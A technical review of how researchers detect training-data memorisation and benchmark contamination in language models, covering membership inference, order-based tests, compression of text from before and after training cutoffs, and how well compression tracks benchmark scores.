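Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test LiRA, one of the strongest membership inference methods. For each text, LiRA compares the target model's loss with the losses of reference models trained on the text and of reference models not trained on it. The target models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on each text once, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Among these models, LiRA's highest AUC was 0.699, for one with 85 million parameters,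 and its AUC for the largest was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier, raising the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 with one pass through all the data to 0.744 with two passes through half of it.

The membership inference formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to their small models helps to explain why such attacks struggle. To check it, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of text and classified every 64-token piece whose loss fell below a threshold as training data. The F1 score, for which 0.5 is guessing, was 0.96 at about 0.8 training tokens per parameter, 0.71 at 3.2 and 0.55 at 7. With r as the number of training tokens per parameter, their fitted curve is roughly

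F1 = 0.5 + 0.67 / (1 + e^(0.52r − 1.12))

The equation in their paper has the ratio of capacity to data upside down, but their table of predictions agrees with this version. At r = 20 the curve is within 0.0001 of guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has an r of nearly 1,900. The amount it can store about each passage is much less than the ordinary differences in code length between passages.

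The curve describes an attack that uses only the model's own loss. With reference models, Hayes and colleagues did clearly better than guessing at 20 tokens per parameter, so reference models recover some evidence that a loss threshold misses. Banaei and colleagues used an almost ideal reference to test how much evidence there is. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing a small part of the data with one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The reference was the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

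On the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents inserted once, training raised the average log-probability by 0.0221 natural-log units per token, which is about 0.03 bits, or 0.1 percentage points of compression rate at four bytes per token. The average effect is beyond doubt, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that the AUC was only 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the method detected 3.8% of the inserted ones. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score detected 8.8%.

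Even a 1% rate of false alarms is too high when training documents are rare. If 1,000 documents in a pool of 500,000 were in the training data, the method would correctly flag 38 of them and wrongly flag about 4,990 others. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged documents would be training data.

Some documents are much easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at the same rate of false alarms. They also inserted some scientific papers from the preprint site arXiv into the training data up to 32 times, and the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. With 8 copies, they identified 79% of the papers. With 32, the saving was about 1.05 bits per token, or 3.3 percentage points of compression rate. But all these copies appeared in the final stage of training,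 and copies scattered through earlier training would probably have had less effect.

Evidence can also be combined across documents. With the near-ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. This is encouraging for compression tests, which use whole collections, but the method needs unseen documents of the same kind. When Banaei and colleagues compared unseen StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The test also needed 87 pairs instead of 13 when it used the weaker reference that an outsider could most easily get, an earlier published version of the same model.

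### Testing for a preferred order

Oren and colleagues avoid the need for a reference model by using the order of the examples in a dataset. If the order is arbitrary and a model has never seen the dataset, the published order should be no more probable than any other. The simplest test calculates the probability of the whole dataset in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value is

(number of random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

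If none of 99 random orders scores higher than the published one, the p-value is 0.01. Oren and colleagues get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles by dividing the dataset into about 50 parts, comparing the published order's score with the average score of shuffled orders in each part, and combining the results.

They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. The method could not detect the three test sets that appeared only once. It became reasonably reliable when a test set appeared about four times, and at ten times the p-values were below one in ten billion. They then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on the ARC science questions, was borderline given how many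 tests they had run.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every 7-billion-parameter model it tested except the base version of Gemma. The flagged datasets include XQuAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If those questions are next to each other in the file, the published order is easier to predict, even for a model that has never seen it. Oren and colleagues guard against this error by testing a control model that could not have trained on the benchmarks.

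The test is also badly suited to enwik9, because neighbouring articles in a Wikipedia dump are often on related subjects. It could miss real overlap too, because developers usually treat each article as a separate document and shuffle them. A model could therefore memorise thousands of articles without learning their order in the file.

### Compression before and after the cutoff

Li and colleagues measured how compression changed across data from 83 months, January 2017 to November 2023, instead of testing particular texts. They tested 14 open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on six sources. For Wikipedia, they saved a monthly version of each of 500 articles. They also collected BBC front-page news, new or heavily changed code from 75 GitHub projects, arXiv papers, BBC images and recorded speech. The compression rates all exclude the size of the model.

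Few developers had published exact cutoffs, so Li and colleagues treated 2017 to 2022 as the training period and 2023 as unseen text for every model. The table gives the compression rate for 2023 and, in brackets, the change from the earlier period in percentage points. A positive change means worse compression.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | BBC news | GitHub code | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7.75% (+0.33) | 8.53% (+0.40) | 4.45% (+0.29) | 9.19% (−0.09) |
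| LLaMA-65B | 4.67% (+1.10) | 7.99% (+0.75) | 3.76% (+0.45) | 8.38% (−0.02) |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.54% (+0.22) | 8.11% (+0.36) | 4.46% (+0.13) | 9.09% (−0.13) |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.00% (+0.62) | 7.37% (+0.71) | 3.77% (+0.27) | 8.24% (−0.06) |
| Mistral-7B | 7.64% (+0.12) | 7.83% (+0.40) | 4.04% (+0.09) | 8.37% (−0.09) |
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.37% (−0.03) | 9.57% (+0.22) | 3.48% (+0.49) | 9.89% (−0.18) |
| gzip | 37.66% (−0.12) | 37.29% (+0.80) | 16.21% (−1.73) | 33.00% (−0.07) |

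The largest gap is LLaMA-65B's on Wikipedia, where its compression rate rose from about 3.57% to 4.67%. This is an increase of 31%, although Li and colleagues' text puts it at 20%. On text from 2017 to 2022, LLaMA-65B's rate was better than LLaMA-7B's by 11% on news, 10% on arXiv papers and 52% on Wikipedia. If the larger model were simply better at predicting English, its improvements should have been more similar across the three. Memorisation of these 500 Wikipedia articles is the most likely reason for much of the difference.

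Chinchilla's compression rate on enwik9 improved by only 19% between its 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. This is much closer to LLaMA's improvement on news than to LLaMA's improvement on Li and colleagues' articles, which suggests less recall. However, the short chunks and raw markup of the enwik9 test also make recall harder.

The Wikipedia gap probably understates LLaMA-65B's recall, because the 2023 versions are revisions of the same articles and keep much of the old text. If a fifth of the 2023 text were new and LLaMA-65B compressed the rest to 3.57%, as before, the new text would need a rate of about 9.1% to produce the overall rate of 4.67%.

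CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, compressed the 2023 code best of all the models, but it also had the largest gap of the 7B models. Its compression rate on code worsened by 16%, compared with 3% for Llama-2-7B, so some of the benefit of the extra training seems to have been specific to older projects.

The arXiv papers show no such gap. Every language model compressed the 2023 papers slightly better than the older ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to the consistent style of academic writing. LLaMA's training data included arXiv papers, so this is some evidence that a model can train on a source without a large drop in its code length for documents from that source.

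All the models made the images and speech larger, at 146% to 212% of their original size, whereas Chinchilla had compressed both to less than half. This may be because Li and colleagues fed in the data as special byte tokens, which rarely appear in training data, instead of ordinary text characters.

Li and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign of robustness and rate Mistral-7B best of the smaller models. But Mistral's developers released it in September 2023 without stating a cutoff. If its training data included text from early 2023, the data overlapped with the supposedly unseen period, and that alone would make the gap smaller. One way to estimate an unknown cutoff, used in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) and in earlier work, is to find the month whose versions of Wikipedia articles have the lowest relative perplexity.

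### FreshBench and later tests

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, introduced FreshBench, which combines compression of recent text with questions about future events. They compared each model's bits per character on text from the months after its release with its average for the six months before. On Wikipedia, the average change was less than 2% for every model. On BBC news, it ranged from a 3% improvement to a 5.6% deterioration, with a general upward trend over the years.

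These small changes are weak evidence against memorisation because FreshBench uses each model's release date instead of its training cutoff. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, but most of its training data dated from 2020 or earlier, so text from the six months before release was also mostly unseen. FreshBench's absolute figures for Wikipedia also look wrong. Its figure for Llama 2 13B is 0.041 bits per character, about a twelfth of what Li and colleagues' results imply, so only the relative changes are usable.

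Zhu and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia results stay flat because new articles are mostly about old subjects. They had GPT-4o classify about 500 samples from each source, and it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia text as historical and 92% of the BBC text as recent. A new article about ancient India, for example, may contain no facts that are new to the model.

The event-prediction test used 2,769 questions from a forecasting website. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62% before its release to 39% in the first period after it. Some of this drop must come from training data that revealed how earlier events turned out. But the questions also vary in difficulty, since every model in this analysis did best on questions from before 2020, years before most of the models' training cutoffs.

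Whether models do worse on questions about papers from after their cutoffs can depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) made two kinds of question from the same arXiv papers. Most models did worse on the later papers when they had to fill in words missing from the original text, but not when they answered new questions that another language model had written from the papers. Li and colleagues found no such decline in how well models compressed arXiv papers, even though a compression test also uses the original wording. One possible reason is that the fill-in questions remove only words with substantive content. A compression rate averages over every word, so worse recall of a few of them may hardly change it.

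### How changes in language create a gap

Text from after the cutoff contains new names, events and turns of phrase, so it differs from older text even if a model has memorised nothing. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment in which a language model's perplexity rose on text from after its training period, and warns that higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse performance on practical tasks.

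*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measures this effect with models pretrained on text from single years. If L(s, t) is the loss on test text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year corrects for how hard that year's text is to predict. In all three collections of text, the excess loss grew smoothly as the training and test years moved further apart. A gap in loss caused only by memorised documents should appear abruptly at the cutoff and then stay roughly level, so a gradual increase points to changes in language and subject.

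Changes in language can also hide a gap between a model's results on old and new text. Zhu and colleagues found that arXiv papers became much easier to compress around March 2024, and suggest that researchers had begun to write more like chatbots. A model could then compress old papers it had partly memorised and new papers that were more predictable equally well.

A compressor such as gzip has no training data, so it gives a rough check on whether the text itself has changed. On BBC news, gzip's rate worsened by about 2% in 2023 and LLaMA-7B's by about 5%, so the news may have become somewhat harder to compress. On code, gzip's rate improved by 10% while the language models' rates got worse. The check is rough because gzip's rate doesn't reflect how hard it is to predict a new politician's name.

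*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gives a clear reason not to treat every decline in scores as a sign of contamination. All nine models it tested scored lower on the newest puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 percentage points. Among models with stated cutoffs in June 2026, the largest drops were 24 points for Grok 4.7 and 16 for Sonnet 5.5. Those cutoffs cover the newest puzzles, so a lack of exposure can't explain the drops. There were only 56 new puzzles, and six of the nine drops were within twice their standard error.

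### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Testing two models on the same two periods removes some of this ambiguity. In the following invented example, both models trained on text from 2020, but only the later model trained on text from 2022.

| | Text from 2020 | Text from 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a 2020 cutoff | 8.0% | 9.0% | +1.0 |
| Model with a 2022 cutoff | 7.8% | 8.2% | +0.4 |

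Lost recall may not explain the whole increase of 1.0 percentage points in the earlier model's rate, because the later model also did worse on the 2022 text, by 0.4 points, despite having trained on it. If the 2022 text was harder for both models by the same amount, only 0.6 points of the earlier model's increase come from not having trained on that period. Comparing each model's change rather than its absolute rate also allows for the later model being slightly better in general.

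The assumption of equal difficulty may fail if the models differ greatly in size or training, so the best pairs come from the same family, such as LLaMA and Llama 2. Li and colleagues found that these two models had similar compression rates on Wikipedia and BBC news text from 2017 to 2020. After that, LLaMA's rates rose quickly, while Llama 2's stayed steadier until its own cutoff in September 2022. Since both models compressed the same text, a general increase in difficulty can't explain why they diverged when they did.

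Memorisation does not account for all of the remaining 0.6 points. The later model's training data also cover the events of 2022 and the names involved, which would help it compress any document from that year. A developer could separate this effect from recall of particular documents by keeping some 2022 documents out of training. If, for example, the later model compressed those documents to 8.5% and similar ones in its training data to 8.2%, then 0.3 of the 0.6 points would come from training on the documents themselves and the other 0.3 from learning about the period.

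Banaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's gain on a paper comes from training on that paper and how much comes from training on similar ones. Training on arXiv papers produced a gain of 0.0421 natural-log units per token on other arXiv papers that had been kept out of training. Inserting a paper once added only another 0.0232, so about two thirds of the total gain on an inserted paper came from similar documents. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a model with secret training data, because they don't know which documents its developers left out.

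## Compression of new text and benchmark scores

Better compressors tend to get higher benchmark scores, and researchers often cite this correlation as evidence that compression measures intelligence. On old text, overlap with the training data could produce some of the correlation, because a model trained on more of the web is more likely to have seen both the compression text and the benchmark questions. Testing compression on text published after the models' training removes much of the overlap with the compression text. If the correlation remains, recall of that text can't fully explain it.

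In an early comparison, *Ranking LLMs by compression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well five models compressed Wikipedia text from text8. They did nothing to reduce overlap between this text and the models' training data. They concluded that better compressors also do better on language tasks, but they compared only two or three models on each task. With two models, the compression and task rankings agree half the time by chance.

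### A test of 31 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, ran the first broad test. They took 31 models from many organisations, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, and used the average score on 12 benchmarks as their measure of intelligence. They divided the benchmarks into three areas and collected recent text to match each one.

| Area | Benchmarks | Text to compress | Collected in 2023 | Correlation |
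|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 5 | 131 million characters of web pages | September to October | −0.935 |
| Coding | 3 | 98 million characters of GitHub code, mainly Python | June to September | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 101 million characters of arXiv papers | September to October | −0.953 |

The correlations are negative because fewer bits per character mean better compression. Across all three areas, the correlation was −0.93, and a straight-line fit predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Only the 19 general-purpose models took all the tests, so the overall correlation is based on at most 19 models. The other 12 specialise in code or mathematics.

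Huang and colleagues gave every model a window of 1,900 tokens. A longer window would have helped some models compress the text but not answer the benchmarks' short questions. The test needs little text, since on web pages the correlation between compression and benchmark scores stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

The correlation was weaker when the text did not match the benchmarks. For example, the published scores imply a correlation of about −0.83 between knowledge scores and the compression of code. This is weaker than −0.935, but still very strong for two things with so little in common. Predicting Python code does not help a model answer trivia questions, so something else, such as model size, must be improving both.

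MMLU scores had one of the weaker correlations with the compression of web pages, at −0.890. The correlation strengthened to −0.930 when Huang and colleagues used textbooks, which are closer to the exam's subject matter. But they gathered the textbooks from the internet without limiting them to new ones, so the stronger correlation came from text the models were more likely to have seen.

Even the main collections were not entirely new. The web pages came from a crawl in September and October 2023, but a crawler also collects pages that have been online for years. Some of the models, such as Jamba and StarCoder2, appeared in 2024, so their training data could include text from the test period. Huang and colleagues also published their collections for others to use, so the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include all three. Testing such a model would require newer text.

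### The Qwen models and mathematics

The mathematics correlation of −0.953 excludes three models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Huang and colleagues checked the benchmarks with Min-K% Prob, the method based on a text's least likely tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH, the Qwen models assigned those tokens much higher probabilities than the other models did. They concluded that Qwen may have trained on the practice problems of both benchmarks and on the test problems of MATH, so they left it out when they fitted the line.

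Their published scores are enough to recalculate the line from the other 19 models and compare it with Qwen's results.

| Model | Bits per character on mathematics papers | Average score the line predicts | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.483 | 26% | 35.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.450 | 35% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 0.415 | 44% | 58.1% |

Llemma 34B, a model specialised in mathematics, compressed the papers to 0.416 bits per character, almost exactly as well as Qwen 72B, but averaged only 42.3% on the benchmarks. Adding the three Qwen models back weakens the correlation from −0.95 to about −0.89.

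Compression of new text is useful for spotting models that may have been trained on benchmark questions. Such training can raise a model's benchmark scores but does little to help it predict new research papers, so a score far above the line relating compression to benchmark scores is a reason to look more closely.

It doesn't prove that the model memorised the test. Qwen 72B also beat Llemma 34B by 17 percentage points on mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, for which Huang and colleagues reported no sign of exposure. Training on many exam-style problems could raise scores on all such tests, even if the training data contained no test questions. It could also make the tokens in GSM8K more predictable, and Min-K% Prob can't reliably tell predictable text from text the model has seen.

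DeepSeek's coding models were also consistently above the line on two programming benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had used private training data resembling those tasks, but they could not reliably check this and kept the models in the fit. Their choice of outliers to exclude therefore depended on what one imperfect detector could find.

The format of a benchmark also affects how closely its scores track compression. For their main results on MMLU, Huang and colleagues hid the answer options and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. When they used the usual format with lettered options, the Qwen models and 01.AI's Yi models gained 15 to 23 points, while Falcon 7B lost 14. Their tables imply that the correlation with compression then weakens from −0.89 to about −0.66. They regard the large gains as possible overfitting to multiple-choice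 questions. Scores in the lettered format also depend on the simpler skill of connecting an answer with its letter, and Falcon 7B's score of 27.7% is barely above guessing.

### Eighty models and text from July 2026

A collection of new text has to be replaced as it ages. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) describes a benchmark that regularly replaces its text. The benchmark is the closest in use to Branwen's proposed test on future Wikipedia edits, although its organisers collect the text after publication and test models that anyone can download.

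For their September 2026 paper, Tan and colleagues tested 80 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to become assistants. The test text dated from July 2026, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories: fiction, news, encyclopedia articles in English and other languages, five kinds of scientific paper and five kinds of code or documentation. They removed near-duplicates within the collection and cut every sample to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that all the models compressed the same text. The scores are raw compression rates.

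Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best average rate, 6.00%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, from 2023, had 7.59%. Most of the variation followed the number of parameters. With P as the number of parameters in billions, the best-fitting curve was

compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

This gives about 8.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 7.1% for 7 billion and 6.5% for 30 billion. The curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models, but only 59.4% for non-English encyclopedia articles, probably because developers differ in how much non-English text they use.

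Tan and colleagues then compared the compression of scientific papers and code with accuracy on MMLU. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783), and −0.871 when they included all 14 categories. They used the lettered format that had weakened the correlation for Huang and colleagues. One difference is that Tan and colleagues' models ranged from 0.1 to 36 billion parameters, and the smallest are bad at both tasks, which makes a strong correlation easier to get.

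In their paper, Uncheatable Eval's developers acknowledge three ways in which such new text could be in the training data of released models. It may contain copies of older material, as when a new GitHub project includes an old library. Training cutoffs and publication dates are often uncertain. The test text is also public, so the next generation of models can train on it. On their website's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, however, the developers call it "impossible" for such text to be in released models' training data.

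The leaderboard provides a rough check on the second problem. In a copy from late November 2026, the rates are about 0.3 percentage points higher than in the July test, presumably because the text has changed. Llama 2 7B's average rose from 7.59% to 7.91% and Gemma 4 31B's from 6.00% to 6.29%. Llama 2 is too old to have trained on text from 2026, so if Gemma had trained on much of the July text but not the newer text, its rate should have risen more than Llama 2's, but it rose slightly less. The check wouldn't detect old material that both models had trained on.

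Sample length can change the ranking of models with similar scores, even without training data overlap. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with RWKV7 7.2B, a recurrent model, which carries forward a summary of earlier text instead of accessing all of it directly. On scientific papers, RWKV7 was 0.07 points better than Qwen3 in the second kilobyte but 0.37 points worse between 16 and 32 kilobytes.

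### How much of the correlation is model size

Larger models compress better, and they also answer more questions correctly. The two would therefore correlate even if compression had no further connection with ability. The usual way to allow for this is a partial correlation, which estimates the correlation that would remain among models of equal size:

(r_cm − r_cs × r_ms) / √((1 − r_cs²) × (1 − r_ms²))

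Here r_cm is the correlation between compression and MMLU, r_cs between compression and size, and r_ms between MMLU and size. Tan and colleagues' figures for all 14 categories give an r_cm of −0.871 and, from the fitted curve, an r_cs of roughly −0.96. They do not report r_ms, and the partial correlation depends heavily on it. The partial correlation would be about −0.6 if r_ms were 0.8, but only about −0.1 if r_ms were 0.9. The reported correlation of −0.871 is therefore compatible with either a substantial link between compression and MMLU beyond size or almost none.

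Huang and colleagues published enough scores for a more direct check. Seventeen of their general-purpose models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Among these, the average knowledge score correlates at 0.92 with the logarithm of the parameter count and at −0.93 with compression of web pages. Parameter count therefore predicts these models' knowledge scores about as well as compression does.

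Comparing only models of similar size removes most of this effect.

| Area | All models in the fit | Models with 6 to 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.94 | −0.81 (7 models) |
| Coding | −0.94 | −0.96 (10 models) |
| Mathematics, without Qwen | −0.95 | −0.94 (8 models) |

These groups are small, and the knowledge correlation depends a lot on Mistral 7B, weakening to −0.67 without it. But the coding and mathematics correlations are about as strong as before, so model size can't explain them. A 6.7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek compressed Python better than Llama 1 65B and scored 46.6% on the coding benchmarks, compared with 26.8% for the Llama model.

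Among models of equal size, training is the most likely reason that better compression goes with higher benchmark scores. DeepSeek trained its coding models on a lot of code, which improved both their predictions of code and their ability to write it. Compression can still be a useful measure of ability without being a cause of it, but a developer who improved compression alone might see no improvement in benchmark scores.

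Compression seems to rank models well when they differ greatly in ability, but poorly when they are nearly equal. Some evidence for the latter comes from Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 versions of one network, in which compression of the benchmarks' own text hardly correlated with scores. Those versions differed only in their tokenizers, so no large differences in size or training could drive both measures.

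Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that compression measures more than one skill. They tested whether models that did unusually well on one kind of text also did so on others, after an adjustment that they describe in one place as removing the effect of size and in another as removing the model's overall score. The adjusted results had a correlation of 0.838 between scientific papers and code, 0.812 between news and fiction, and −0.015 between code and news. Doing better than expected on code therefore did not predict doing so on news, and the choice of text can determine which model looks more intelligent.

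### Compression relative to computing cost

Another way to allow for size is to include it in the score. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, tested 52 open models and divided the number of bits each one saved by a measure of how much computing it required:

information capacity = (T − L + b) / log₂ N

Information capacity is (T − L + b) / log₂ N, where T is the average size of a token's text in bits, L is the average code length per token in bits, and N is the number of arithmetic operations per token. The constant b is chosen so that large and small models of the same series get nearly equal scores. On a mixture of text types, b was −24. Qwen3 8B had a T of 33.80, an L of 2.87 and a log₂ N of 33.8, so its information capacity was (33.80 − 2.87 − 24) / 33.8, or 0.205.

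Subtracting the constant 24 from a T of about 31 leaves only 7 bits, so small differences in T have a large effect on the score. Llama 3.1 8B had a T of 32.84 and an L of 2.82. Its compression rate, L/T, was 8.6%, almost the same as Qwen3 8B's 8.5%, but its information capacity was only 0.178, mostly because its tokens cover slightly less text. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation above 0.98 between information capacity and the average amount of text per token. That correlation is reasonable in a measure of efficiency, because a model that splits text into fewer tokens needs less computation, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well a model predicts.

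Yuan and colleagues also compared information capacity with benchmark scores for models that use 7 to 12 billion parameters per token. Information capacity was most strongly linked with MMLU scores when measured on English text. On C-Eval, which uses questions from Chinese exams, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.0%, Gemma 3 12B 61.1% and Qwen3 8B 83.4%. The three model series ranked in the same order for information capacity on Chinese text. Three models are too few to establish much, but the result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that the text should match the task.

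The study does not reduce overlap. Three of its five text collections (FineWeb-Edu, its Chinese counterpart and FinePDFs) are public datasets that developers use for pretraining.

Its results help to show how training affects compression. The 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama's code length on the mixed text fell from 3.29 bits per token after 0.5 trillion training tokens to 2.74 after 3 trillion. Increasing the training data from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 had much less effect, reducing the 72-billion-parameter model's code length only from 2.518 to 2.507 bits. A developer can therefore spend far more on training a model with little change in its compression score.

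### Why the tests use only base models

Later training can make a model more useful but worse at compression. Yuan and colleagues found that the information capacity of ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Its size and tokenizer stayed the same, so the drop came from predicting text less well. Such training teaches a model to produce good answers, but compressing text well requires predicting whatever people actually wrote, including mistakes and bad arguments.

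Both Huang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues therefore excluded such models, so their correlations can't show whether compression tracks the abilities that developers add after pretraining, such as extended reasoning or using software tools. Some developers also keep their base models private, so Yuan and colleagues couldn't properly measure OpenAI's gpt-oss or Microsoft's Phi-4, although anyone can download the finished versions.

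Huang and colleagues argue that models acquire most of their intelligence in pretraining and that it changes little afterwards. This view was common in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and to work as agents. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Two base models with the same compression score could have very different abilities after this training.

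### Whether contaminated benchmarks change the ranking

Measuring compression on new text avoids overlap between that text and the training data, but the benchmarks in these correlations are old and public, so models may have trained on them. If contamination added 10 percentage points to every model's score, the ranking and the correlation with compression would not change, so a high correlation is not evidence that the benchmarks are uncontaminated. If it added 10 points to only some models' scores, those models could overtake better ones.

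Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimated how much contamination raises benchmark scores. They searched the training data of four Llama 1 and three Pythia models for passages from 13 benchmarks. They calculated the gain as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the questions without significant matches. For instance, a model that got 60% on the whole benchmark and 50% on the questions without significant matches would have an estimated gain of 10 percentage points.

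For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18% on HumanEval, which contains programming problems, and 25% on Big Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks. It was at least 10 points on three other benchmarks, including MMLU. The gains for the largest Pythia model were only about 2 to 8 points. Llama's training data contained more matches, and Llama seemed to benefit more from each one. In about half of the combinations of model family and benchmark, larger models gained more than smaller ones. On a few easier benchmarks, larger Llama models gained less, perhaps because they already did well on the clean questions.

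These estimates may be too high. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the definition of a match that gave the clearest gain, which favours large estimates. The questions with matches may also have been easier. One GSM8K question about assembling toys counted as contaminated because the training data contained the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models answered it correctly and the two smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues think this is probably a real effect of contamination, but larger models are also better at arithmetic.

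Unequal gains could change the ranking, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether they did. The Llama models generally scored far higher than the Pythia models, so Llama might stay ahead even after a correction of 10 or 20 points.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested the ranking directly, using existing results for 47 public models on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks. Each question appeared in its original wording and, as in Reddy and Karmakar's test, as a paraphrase. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two versions was 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. With newly written questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

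Xiao and Cheng's method can detect strong contamination. They also ranked versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test questions. Switching to the paraphrases lowered one of these models by 17 places and another by 10, and raised a version trained only on the practice problems by two.

Only three of the 188 combinations of public model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both the paraphrases and the new questions. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which scored 16.4 points higher on the original GSM8K questions than on the paraphrases. Huang and colleagues had used a different method and suspected that earlier models from the same developer had been exposed to GSM8K, so the two results support each other.

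The title of Xiao and Cheng's paper is stronger than this evidence supports in one respect. They measured each public model against the median of the group, so contamination shared equally by all the models would not show up in the results. They acknowledge this limit, and rely on earlier studies for the claim that contamination raises scores. Their method can also miss models trained on paraphrases of the test. This could matter because, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), training on altered copies of test examples can help almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

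A rank correlation of 0.997 is also easier to reach when the models differ widely in ability. Contamination that adds two points to a score wouldn't move a weak model past a strong one, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores, and people often use leaderboards to choose between such models.

A small amount of memorisation could close the gap between models with similar compression rates. On Tan and colleagues' July text, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had an average rate of 6.24% and Mistral Small 24B had 6.28%. If a memorised passage compresses to about 0.4% of its size, as in the earlier estimate for Chinchilla, Mistral would match Qwen by memorising 0.7% of the text. Llama 2 7B would have to have memorised about 22% of the text, which was published three years after its release, to match Gemma 4 31B.
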